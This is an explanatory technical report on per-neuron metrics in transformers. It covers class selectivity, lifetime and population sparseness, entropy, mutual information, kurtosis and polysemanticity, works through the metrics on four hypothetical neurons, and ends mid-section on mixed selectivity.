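# Per-Neuron Metrics of Selectivity, Polysemanticity and Dominance in Transformers

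## What a neuron in a transformer is and what can be measured about it

Per-neuron metrics are numbers that each describe a single unit of a neural network. Some measure how unevenly the unit responds to different inputs, others how many unrelated things activate it, and others how much the network's output depends on it. This report covers transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models and many image models. Researchers borrowed many of these metrics from neuroscience, where they describe living cells. This causes some problems because a transformer neuron is much simpler than a cell and, in one or two respects, stranger.

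A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small patches in an image. Each token gets a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and the layers of the network update that vector in turn. A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block, also called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so that after layer $\ell$

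$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a language model converts it into a score for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can separate it into its terms and examine what each one contributed.

### The feed-forward block as a sum over neurons

Feed-forward blocks typically hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*. Each block is a collection of neurons, and "neuron" will mean one hidden unit of such a block unless a study counts something else. Neuron $i$ has a vector of input weights $w_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, both as long as the residual stream. If $x$ is the residual stream after a rescaling step called normalization, then, leaving out constant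 terms,

$$h_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i h_i\, v_i .$$

The dot product $w_i \cdot x$ measures how far the current vector points along the neuron's input weights. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then transforms this number into $h_i$, the neuron's activation at that token. ReLU, the oldest common choice of nonlinearity, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and GELU is a smoothed version of it. The block multiplies $v_i$ by $h_i$ and adds the result to the stream. Since $v_i$ is fixed after training, a neuron can change how much of $v_i$ it adds from one token to the next, but not the direction of $v_i$.

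Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) read the feed-forward block this way in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. The 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 3,072 neurons per layer, so each token receives about 37,000 of these small additions. The researchers compared an output vector with the model's vocabulary to list the words whose scores it raises. For one GPT-2 neuron, the list begins with drinks, coffee, tea and soda.

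Most recent language models use a more complicated neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single set of input weights with two, a gate vector $g_i$ and a linear vector $u_i$, and multiplied the results:

$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

This is the SwiGLU neuron of the Llama and Qwen models. Google's Gemma models use GELU instead of SiLU. In Shazeer's tests, the gated versions predicted held-out text slightly better than ReLU at equal size and computation, though he offered no explanation. A gated neuron needs three vectors instead of two, so he cut the number of neurons per block from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the totals equal. Neuron counts in older, ungated models and newer, gated ones are therefore not quite comparable.

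This multiplication also changes which values an activation can take. ReLU never gives a negative number, and GELU never goes below about −0.17. In a gated neuron, the linear factor has no lower bound, so neither does the activation. If the gate product is 2 and the linear product is −3, SiLU turns the 2 into about 1.76 and the activation is about −5.3, so the block subtracts about 5.3 times the output vector. If the gate product is −1 and the linear product is still −3, SiLU turns the −1 into about −0.27 and the activation is about +0.8.

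### Why single neurons, and why perhaps not

No coordinate of the residual stream is special, because rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix to match, would (apart from some details of normalization) give a model with the same behaviour and entirely different coordinates. This does not hold inside the feed-forward block, where the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0), but rotating the pair counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the choice of axes, which here are the neurons, and such a set of axes is usually called a privileged basis. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, give this as the reason to expect meaningful features in feed-forward neurons more than in coordinates of the stream.

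The argument shows that the axes are special to the computation, but not that they correspond to anything a person would recognize. There is some direct evidence that they do. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compared several sets of directions inside a mid-sized GPT-2 by how well they represented simple grammatical properties, such as whether a token is a plural noun or a past-tense verb. The neurons represented these properties best. The result is modest because the properties were chosen in advance and tested in one small model.

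Stronger evidence comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They measured how few units of Llama 3.1 8B are enough to preserve its choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit of the same kind is fixed at its average value. It took about a hundred times fewer neurons than coordinates of the block's output, which lies in the residual stream and has no privileged axes. With a better selection method, about 200 neurons preserved the behaviour almost perfectly. However, a small set of neurons can be enough for one narrow task even if some of them have more than one meaning.

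The doubt about neurons comes from *superposition*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features almost perpendicular directions that overlap in the same neurons. For example, suppose two neurons represent three features with the activation pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. As long as the features rarely occur together, the pair identifies which one is present. But an activation of −0.5 in the first neuron alone could mean either of two features. Thousands of neurons have room for far more such directions, with a little interference among them.

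Superposition is a property of a whole layer. The corresponding property of a single neuron is *polysemanticity*, which means that the neuron responds to several unrelated features. A neuron that responds to one coherent feature is monosemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity and treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. If a layer had three neurons and three features, and each feature was spread across all three neurons, every neuron would be polysemantic even though the layer has as many neurons as features.

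*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which showed how polysemanticity arises in very small networks, reports clean and polysemantic neurons side by side in the same layer, and describes neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models as often extremely polysemantic. Voita and colleagues found more selective neurons in the early layers of Meta's OPT models. In the largest, with 66 billion parameters, 5,351 neurons each detect between one and five tokens, mostly variants of a single word. Their explanation is that shallow features, such as individual words, are few enough for some to have their own neurons in a large model, while the finer concepts of later layers are too many. If that is right, the share of clean neurons depends on the model and the layer, and has to be measured case by case.

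### The routine borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have studied single cells for decades by varying a stimulus and recording the cell's response. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), comparing methods for studying biological and artificial neurons, call the result a tuning curve, a plot of the cell's response against some property of the stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel found edge detectors in the visual cortex this way. Curves are awkward to compare across many cells, so researchers summarize each one with a single number, such as how peaked it is. The same numbers can be computed for neurons in transformers with little change to the method, using texts or images as stimuli and activations instead of firing rates.

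Artificial networks differ from the brain in two ways that affect how per-neuron metrics can be interpreted. The first is that researchers have fuller access to them. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) notes that researchers can measure every unit in an artificial network at once in response to any input, know all the connections, and make precise changes. Neuroscientists have mostly had to work with the cells they could record, and the paper attributes the field's long attention to neatly tuned cells partly to that constraint. Anyone who has a model's weights can score every neuron, including the unremarkable ones, and then alter a neuron to check whether its score predicted the effect.

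The second difference is that a transformer neuron's activation can be negative, whereas a cell's firing rate cannot, and the indices made for cells assume non-negative values. For a gated neuron, the sign is partly arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that reversing both the linear input vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Every activation changes sign, though, so a metric that keeps only positive values can give the same neuron two different scores. A metric that averages raw values can miss strong activations, because +5 on half the tokens and −5 on the other half average to zero. Gerstner and Schütze also describe a neuron in the language model OLMo-7B whose negative activations promote the word "when" and whose positive activations suppress it.

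Even small negative values can matter a good deal to what a model does. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied the pre-activation, the number that goes into the nonlinearity. In a gated model this is the gate product alone, not the neuron's activation. In three models of seven to eight billion parameters, they picked the 1 percent of units in each layer whose pre-activations departed furthest from a bell curve, and set only those units' negative values to zero. Accuracy on grammar tests dropped sharply. They then did the same to the units with the most bell-shaped distributions, and had to alter 20 to 50 percent of each layer to damage general text prediction equally, yet grammar accuracy stayed largely intact. Studying only a neuron's large positive values made sense for ReLU, but it looks hard to defend for these models.

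### Three families of metric

A neuron's formula determines what we can measure about it. Its activation varies with the input, its weights are fixed, and we can modify and rerun the network that contains it.

Activation metrics require a collection of inputs. The researcher runs the model on them, records $h_i$ at each token, and summarizes how often the neuron is active, how concentrated its activity is, and how much higher its activation is on code than on prose. The selectivity measures in the next section are activation metrics, as is the rule Voita and colleagues used to find token detectors. They required that a handful of tokens account for at least 95 percent of a neuron's activations, and that the neuron activate at least 95 percent of the time when one of those tokens appears.

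Weight metrics need no inputs, cover every neuron and take little compute. Gerstner and Schütze used the cosine between each neuron's input and output vectors to sort the neurons in 12 gated models by whether they strengthen or weaken the direction they detect. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons have an output vector with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 to one of their input vectors. Weights alone cannot show how often, if ever, a neuron is active on ordinary text.

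The third family consists of interventions. *Ablation* means replacing a neuron's activation with zero, its average or a value from another input, to see how the model's output changes. A later section covers how much the choice of replacement matters. Recordings give only correlations. He et al. give an example from brain imaging, where regions of the prefrontal cortex are active during deception but researchers still dispute whether they cause any of it. Ablation tests for a cause directly, but it takes at least one new run per neuron and set of inputs, which requires a lot of computation in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore often use *attribution*, which estimates a neuron's effect from gradients, the rates at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly.

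Some useful scores combine different families of measurement. Knittel and Pfister estimated how strongly an earlier neuron drives a later one by multiplying the squared dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input weights by the variance of the earlier neuron's activation. The dot product comes from the weights and the variance from recordings. They then checked the rankings by ablation.

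### Four neurons

The table describes four hypothetical neurons from one layer, recorded on a large text collection with equal parts code, mathematics, prose and dialogue. It gives each neuron's mean activation in each domain and the length of its output vector. No activation is negative.

| Neuron | Code | Maths | Prose | Dialogue | Length of output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
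| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coming sections compute which neuron is the most selective (its responses are the most unequal), which is the most specialized (it is restricted to one domain), and which is the most dominant (it supplies the largest share of what the layer adds to the residual stream). Neurons A, B and D all average 2 over the whole collection, so any difference in their selectivity comes from how they distribute that activity.

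The table includes the last column because activation sizes have no common scale. In a gated neuron, halving the linear input vector and doubling the output vector leaves the model's output unchanged. Neuron A could have an activation of 4 on code and an output vector of length 1 with the same effect. Comparing A's activation of 8 with C's 3 is therefore meaningless without accounting for the lengths of their output vectors. The table reports no interventions, so it can show how large a neuron's contribution is, but not whether the model would behave differently without it.

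The answers also depend on three choices made in building the table, one of which is the dataset. Voita and colleagues looked for "dead" neurons using more than 20 million tokens, and in some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never became active. They acknowledge that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in those tokens. Similarly, the zeros in A's row hold for this dataset but might not hold for a fifth domain.

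The choice of labels also affects the result. If we merge code and maths into "technical" text, and prose and dialogue into "ordinary" text, A and B both average 4 on technical text and 0 on ordinary text. The two neurons looked quite different under the original labels but now look identical, although their activations haven't changed. Finer labels would make A look more selective. Its average of 8 on code might turn out to be 16 on Python and 0 on other code, or 800 at one token in a hundred and 0 at the rest.

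Papers also differ in the unit they analyze, so two papers can report the same metric under the same name and have measured different things. Kong and colleagues use the word "neuron" for the gate part of a gated neuron, before the nonlinearity. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two separate units. *Weight Patching* (2026) ranks neurons together with attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, since both add vectors to the residual stream. Studies of older image networks mostly score a channel, which is a single filter applied at every position in the image. Its response is a grid of numbers, which researchers must reduce to one number before they can score it.

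## Selectivity, or how strongly a neuron prefers some inputs

A neuron is selective when its responses to a chosen set of inputs are unequal. Most measures of selectivity come from recordings in the visual cortex of monkeys. One measure is the width of a cell's tuning curve. *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, a study of cells in a region involved in recognizing objects, counted how many of nine shapes produced more than half of a cell's maximum response. Another is a contrast index, the difference between two responses divided by their sum. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, used this index to compare cells that respond to heads with units in image networks, subtracting the response to a profile from the response to a frontal view. The index is 1 if only the frontal view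 produces a response, −1 if only the profile does, and 0 if both produce the same response. Dividing by the sum cancels the overall firing rate, so researchers can compare cells that fire at different rates.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, extended the contrast from two stimuli to any number of categories. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class, took the highest of these averages, $\mu_{max}$, and compared it with the mean of all the others, $\mu_{-max}$:

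$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}} .$$

Their units were neurons in a small feed-forward network and channels in convolutional image networks. All of them used ReLU, so no average was negative and the index stayed between 0 and 1. Dead channels, for which the formula gives zero divided by zero, received a score of 0. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) follows the same steps for image encoders trained without labels.

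With the four domains in the earlier table as classes, neuron A scores 1 and neuron C scores 0. B's means outside its highest domain are 4, 0 and 0, which average 1.33, so its index is (4 − 1.33)/(4 + 1.33) = 0.5. D also has a maximum of 4, and its other means, 2, 1 and 1, also average 1.33, so it scores 0.5 too. The formula uses only the maximum and the average of the rest, not how the rest is distributed, so it gives the same score to B, which responds equally to two domains, and D, which responds to one domain at least twice as strongly as to any other.

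*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different measure. It takes the $N$ images that activate a neuron most, with $N$ at most 100, and counts the smallest number of classes $M$ that together supply a preset share of that activation. The index is $(N-M)/(N-1)$. If the 100 strongest tokens for neuron C came equally from all four domains and the preset share were 90 percent, $M$ would be 4 and C would score 0.97, although it scores 0 on the other index. The formula suits the paper's 1,000 image classes, but it hardly varies when there are only four.

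### Lifetime sparseness

A measure that uses every response, and not just the highest one and an average, came from work on how many memories a network of neurons can store. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, showed macaques 23 faces and 45 natural scenes and recorded cells that respond mainly to faces. With $r_i$ as the firing rate for stimulus $i$ out of $n$, they computed

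$$a = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2/n} .$$

For a cell that is either on or off, $a$ is the proportion of stimuli that turn it on. A high "sparseness" in this sense therefore means a broad response, which is the opposite of what the word suggests. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, turned the scale round and stretched it to run from 0 to 1:

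$$S = \frac{1-a}{1-1/n} .$$

The stretching is necessary because $a$ cannot fall below $1/n$, its value for a cell that responds to a single stimulus. *Lifetime sparseness* now usually means this $S$, although some researchers leave out the denominator. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* uses $1-a$. This makes no practical difference with its 2,000 images but would lower neuron A's score from 1 to 0.75.

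On the four domains, $S$ is 1 for A, 0.67 for B, 0 for C and 0.36 for D. It separates B from D because the denominator of $a$ contains squares. B's second-highest mean of 4 adds 16 to the sum of squares, while D's lower means of 2, 1 and 1 add only 6 in total. Equivalently, $a = \mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ is the mean response and $\sigma^2$ its variance across stimuli. B and D have the same mean, 2, but their variances are 4 and 1.5. The product $na$ can be read as the effective number of domains to which the neuron responds, which is 1 for A, 2 for B, 2.9 for D and 4 for C.

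The result depends heavily on what counts as no response. Rolls and Tovee's cells had an average $a$ of 0.65, which corresponds to an $S$ of about 0.36. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted each cell's spontaneous firing rate in the same recordings, $a$ fell to 0.33, or an $S$ of about 0.68. They put more weight on the unsubtracted version because the next cell in a network receives the full firing rate. By the same reasoning, zero is a better baseline for a transformer neuron than its average activation, because an activation of zero adds nothing to the residual stream.

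### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy treats the responses as shares of a total. If $p_i = r_i/\sum_j r_j$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one category receives all of the activation and $\log_2 n$ bits when $n$ categories receive equal amounts, so low entropy means high selectivity. D's shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives 1.75 bits. In 1979, Smith and Travers introduced a version for nerve cells, scaled so that equal responses give 1. Rolls and Tovee report that most face cells in an earlier experiment scored between 0.8 and 1.0 on this version. D would score 0.875. Entropy across languages is a common measure of language specialization, which has its own section.

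All of these measures describe how concentrated a neuron's responses are. Mutual information instead measures how much an observer would learn about the category $C$ from the response $R$:

$$I(R;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid R) .$$

Suppose that each of the four neurons always produced its mean activation for the domain. The domains are equally common, so the initial uncertainty about the domain is 2 bits. An activation of 8 in neuron A identifies code, but an activation of 0 leaves three possibilities, so neuron A provides 0.81 bits on average. Neuron D is more informative, providing 1.5 bits on average, because an activation of 4 identifies code, 2 identifies maths, and 1 leaves two possibilities.

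| Neuron | Class selectivity index | Lifetime sparseness | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

A is the most selective neuron by every measure of concentration, yet D carries the most information about the domain. Real networks show the same divergence. Morcos and colleagues trained image networks with and without batch normalization, a rescaling step inside the network, and found that it lowered the class selectivity of the channels but raised their mutual information with the class. (Neither quantity predicted well how much damage removing a unit would do, a result that a later section examines.)

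The mutual information in the table is an upper limit, because real activations vary within a domain and the ranges for different domains overlap. Estimating mutual information requires the whole distribution of responses, and with few samples the estimate is too high because chance differences between categories are counted as information. Rolls and Tovee corrected for this bias and found that a cell's response carried on average 0.4 bits about which of 20 faces the monkey had seen, compared with 0.07 bits about which of 20 other images. Perfect identification would take 4.3 bits, so even for these face cells, each response gave rather little information about which face it was.

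### Lifetime and population sparseness

The formula for $S$ can also be applied to the responses of many neurons to one input. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (Dong and Hu, 2016) describes the data as a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. Lifetime sparseness summarizes one neuron's column, and *population sparseness* summarizes one image's row, which is the whole group's response to that image. For the four example neurons, the population sparseness is 0.19 on code, 0.40 on maths and 0.80 on both prose and dialogue, where neuron C supplies most of the activation.

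High lifetime sparseness does not imply high population sparseness, or vice versa. If every neuron in a layer responded only to code, and all equally strongly, each would have a lifetime sparseness of 1, but the population sparseness on code would be 0. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a modelling study of the visual cortex, reports that the correlation between the two is surprisingly poor for some neural codes. According to *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, Franco and colleagues found the two equal in monkey inferotemporal cortex, an object-recognition region, while Lehky and colleagues found that they differed. In Lehky's data, from 674 cells and 806 images, population sparseness was higher. Tripp showed nearly the same images to two image networks and found that lifetime sparseness was higher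 in each of the last three layers, largely because some units were active only very rarely.

Population sparseness also depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's activations. If we halve neuron A's activations and double its output vector, A's lifetime sparseness is still 1 because the factor cancels, but the population sparseness on code drops from 0.19 to 0.02. Dong and Hu found a similar effect in the image network VGG, where dividing each neuron's responses by their mean left its selectivity unchanged but greatly increased population sparseness.

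### Kurtosis of the responses

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4} .$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and many papers subtract 3 to give "excess kurtosis". A neuron has high kurtosis if its activation is almost always near its average but occasionally far above it. Kurtosis works with negative numbers, which is an advantage for transformers.

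Kurtosis and sparseness can rank neurons differently. On the four domain means, the kurtosis is 2.33 for A, 2 for D and 1 for B, and it is undefined for C, which has no variance. B is the second most selective neuron by sparseness but has the lowest kurtosis any distribution can have, because a response that is high half of the time has no tail. Four numbers are also far too few for kurtosis to be useful. If a neuron has the same activation on a small fraction $p$ of tokens and zero elsewhere, its kurtosis is about $1/p$, so the score depends on rare events that a small sample may not contain. To check this, Dong and Hu showed VGG both Lehky's 806 images and a set of 50,000. They conclude that going from hundreds of stimuli or neurons to thousands can change the findings substantially.

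In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed the kurtosis of each neuron's pre-activations over 100 million tokens. They focused on "universal" neurons, which have a close counterpart in other training runs of the same model, as judged by correlated activations. These neurons had very high kurtosis, and their pre-activations were usually negative with occasional large positive values, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Most of the other neurons had a kurtosis near 3, the value for a normal distribution.

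### Negative activations

In a transformer with GELU or gated neurons, a neuron's average activation for a category can be negative, which makes the class selectivity index invalid. If the means for two categories are 0.5 and −0.4, the index is 0.9/0.1 = 9, although its maximum should be 1. If the second mean is −0.5, the formula divides by zero, and if it is −0.6, the index is −11. Lifetime sparseness can also exceed its maximum of 1. A neuron at +5 in two domains and −5 in the other two has a mean of zero, so $S$ is 1.33, even though the neuron responds equally strongly in all four. Entropy is undefined when some of the shares are negative.

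*Feature contamination* (2024) repaired the index for the GELU neurons of CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions:

$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu}{|\mu_{max}| + |\mu| + \epsilon} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all classes and $\epsilon$, one millionth, prevents division by zero. The score can no longer exceed 1. However, it equals 1, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, whenever $\mu_{max}$ is positive and $\mu$ negative, whatever their sizes. And because $\mu$ includes the preferred class, the scale is different even for ordinary non-negative neurons. A scores 0.6 instead of 1, and B and D both score 0.33. Values from this version are not comparable with those of Morcos and colleagues.

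Taking the absolute value of each activation before averaging avoids the problem, and it means a gated neuron's score doesn't depend on its arbitrary sign. But it merges positive and negative activations, which may occur in quite different contexts, so it seems better to score the two signs separately and report both. Similarly, in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) generated separate verbal descriptions of the positive and negative activations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

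### Tokens, categories and chance

A monkey experiment presents separate images, but tokens come in documents, and neighbouring tokens have much in common. Sparseness depends on whether it is computed over individual inputs or over averages of several. Vinje and Gallant played films that imitated a monkey's eye movements, and computed sparseness over film frames lasting about 14 milliseconds. When they averaged the frames within each simulated fixation, mean sparseness fell from 41 to 23 percent for the smallest images and from 62 to 45 percent for the largest. Averaging over domains can lower sparseness even more. If neuron C's mean of 3 came from an activation of 300 at one token in a hundred in every domain and zero at the rest, its sparseness would be 0.99 over tokens but 0 over domains.

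Class averages can also exaggerate selectivity. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives the example of a unit that responds to ten pictures of cats and nothing else. Its class selectivity index is 1, even though it misses nearly all the cats. Precision, an alternative measure, is the largest share of a unit's top-ranked images that belongs to a single class. For this unit, it is only 0.11.

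Unequal category sizes cause a different error. Suppose a text collection is 70 percent prose and 10 percent each of code, maths and dialogue. Half of neuron D's total activation would then come from prose, even though the neuron is four times as active per token on code as on prose. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* by dividing each category's share of the strongest activations by its share of all tokens. A value of 1 means no preference. Applying the same division to D's total activation gives 2.9 for code, 1.4 for maths and 0.7 each for prose and dialogue, which restores the original per-token ratios.

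A neuron can appear selective by chance when it activates on only a few tokens. If a neuron activates on just three random tokens in a collection with four equally large domains, the probability that all three fall in the same domain is 1 in 16, and in that case the neuron has a perfect score on the index, on sparseness and on entropy. A layer with 10,000 such neurons would contain about 625 with perfect scores. Even for neurons that activate often, a high score is not necessarily remarkable. If the input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve centred on zero, as it roughly might for a random direction in the stream, the neuron's sparseness over tokens is $1 - 1/\pi$, or about 0.68.

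A permutation test checks whether a score like the three-token neuron's could arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the category labels many times, recomputes the score each time, and counts how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. Vinje and Gallant used 1,000 permutations. In language data, the researcher should shuffle labels across whole documents, not individual tokens. If a neuron detects a surname that occurs 40 times in one article, shuffling tokens treats these as 40 independent observations, and the neuron will appear significantly selective for the article's domain. The number of neurons also matters. One model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 98,304, so nearly a thousand would pass a 1 percent significance threshold by chance.

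To test whether single neurons are more selective than arbitrary mixtures of neurons, which permuting labels does not show, a researcher can score random combinations of a layer's neurons and use those scores as the baseline. Gurnee and colleagues used such a baseline when they looked for matching neurons between models, subtracting the best correlation found in a randomly rotated layer. They also reported each statistic as a percentile within the neuron's layer, because layers differ so much that raw values are hard to interpret.

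### Labels that miss the feature

No statistical correction helps if the labels do not include what the neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. If code had more commas than prose, this neuron would look selective for code, and a permutation test would confirm the preference because the difference is real. Rolls and Tovee had this problem with four of their "nonface" scenes, which contained small figures of people that some face cells responded to. They excluded these scenes from the nonface set when they measured information, but they could do this only because they had looked at which images produced the responses.

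Testing a neuron on new data can show that its label is wrong. Dravid and colleagues took two neurons from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, that both activated on JavaScript in a general text collection. One of them also had a close counterpart in another model family. They then used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a separate collection of code in several programming languages. The neuron with a counterpart had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 out of 1. The other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected from random selection. The functions it picked suggest that it responds to web programming and related languages in general. The test covered only one neuron of each kind, so it does not establish how often apparent selectivity fails in this way.

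### Selectivity on the output side

The measures so far describe which inputs activate a neuron, but weight metrics can describe which output tokens it affects. If $v$ is the neuron's output vector and $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to compute the final score of token $t$, then $z_t = v \cdot u_t$ is how much one unit of activation directly raises that score, ignoring the final normalization. *Vocabulary-space kurtosis* is the kurtosis of $z_t** over the vocabulary. It is high when the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. Gurnee and colleagues compute it from cosines instead of dot products, as do Dravid and colleagues, who call it an "output-side selectivity metric".

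A neuron can be highly selective in the outputs it promotes without being selective in the inputs it responds to, and vice versa. For example, a neuron might be active throughout every piece of code but raise only the score of the closing bracket. Its vocabulary-space kurtosis would be high even though its activity is not at all sparse. Another neuron might respond to a single rare phrase and pass the information to a later layer without favouring any particular output token. Its activity would be extremely sparse, but its kurtosis would be close to that of a normal distribution. Vocabulary-space kurtosis is therefore least informative for early layers, whose output vectors mostly serve later layers and not the final prediction. It also can't be computed for vision transformers, which have no vocabulary. For those, Dravid and colleagues had a language model judge whether the 20 images that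 most strongly activated each neuron shared one visual feature.

The formula does not measure whether the tokens are related in meaning. In a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a neuron that raises ten names of drinks by equal amounts has a kurtosis of about 1,000, and so does one that raises ten unrelated words. Because the formula uses a fourth power, a neuron that suppresses ten tokens scores the same as one that promotes them. A single unusual token can also dominate the result. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude "glitch tokens", which the model has hardly seen in training and whose vectors can be extremely long.

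There is still some evidence that neurons with high kurtosis tend to have a single coherent meaning. Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier research had linked to specific concepts in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of the random neurons in Llama and 95 percent in OLMo. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the concept neurons were already known for coherent patterns in the vocabulary. In addition, about one random neuron in ten in Llama and one in twenty in OLMo had a higher kurtosis than the median concept neuron, and random neurons vastly outnumber known concept neurons. Kurtosis is therefore better suited to listing candidates than to confirming that a particular neuron has a single meaning. Dravid and colleagues report that average kurtosis rises with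 model size among neurons shared between models, but they treat kurtosis only as proxy evidence.

Avrahamy and colleagues then used kurtosis as an optimization target. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and searches for a nearby direction with higher vocabulary-space kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens that dominate this direction and repeats the search, 50 times in all, to produce a set of "channels". Applied to the gate vector, ROTATE predicts which inputs activate the neuron from the weights alone. To test these predictions, they had a language model describe each channel and write texts that fit the description, then checked whether these texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. They did for 71 percent of channels in the best layer tested and 46 percent in the worst, against 17 to 25 percent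 for a random baseline.

Removing a channel from the gate vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the inputs that best matched that channel and left it almost unchanged on the others. The output vector's channels cannot be separated by input in this way, because the neuron always adds them all at once.

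## Polysemanticity, or how many unrelated things a neuron responds to

A neuron is polysemantic if its different ROTATE channels match unrelated groups of inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) repeats the standard example, a unit in an old image network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. "Unrelated" is hard to define, so each metric below replaces it with something a computer can calculate, such as the distance between two vectors.

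### What a table of categories cannot decide

A neuron can be unselective and still monosemantic. Neuron C from the earlier table scores 0 on class selectivity and sparseness, but it may respond to a single feature, such as commas, that appears in all four domains. Neuron A is active only on code and has a perfect selectivity score, but it could still be polysemantic if it responds to both import statements and jokes in programmers' comments.

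Neuron B is active only on code and maths. If it responds to symbols such as brackets and equals signs, it is monosemantic, because code and maths both contain them. If it responds to loops in code and to the names of shapes in maths, it is polysemantic. Both cases produce the same row in this table, and would do so in any other table with these categories. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to test the neuron on new inputs, such as prose with many brackets and code comments with none.

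Polysemanticity also differs from superposition, which is a property of a whole layer and only one possible cause of polysemanticity. Neuroscientists use the term *mixed selectivity* for cells whose response depends on several variables of a task. He et al. list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity among the issues that neuroscience and AI interpretability share, but neuroscientists often regard mixed selectivity as useful. For example, suppose a monkey sees one of two pictures, $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, under one of two rules, $r = 0$ or $r = 1$, and should press a button only when $p$ and $r$ differ. A downstream cell that adds up weighted inputs cannot compute this from one cell that signals the picture and another that signals the rule. It can if it also receives input from a third cell that responds only when $p$ and $r$ are both 1, because $r + p - 2rp$ equals 1 when they differ and 0 when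 they match.

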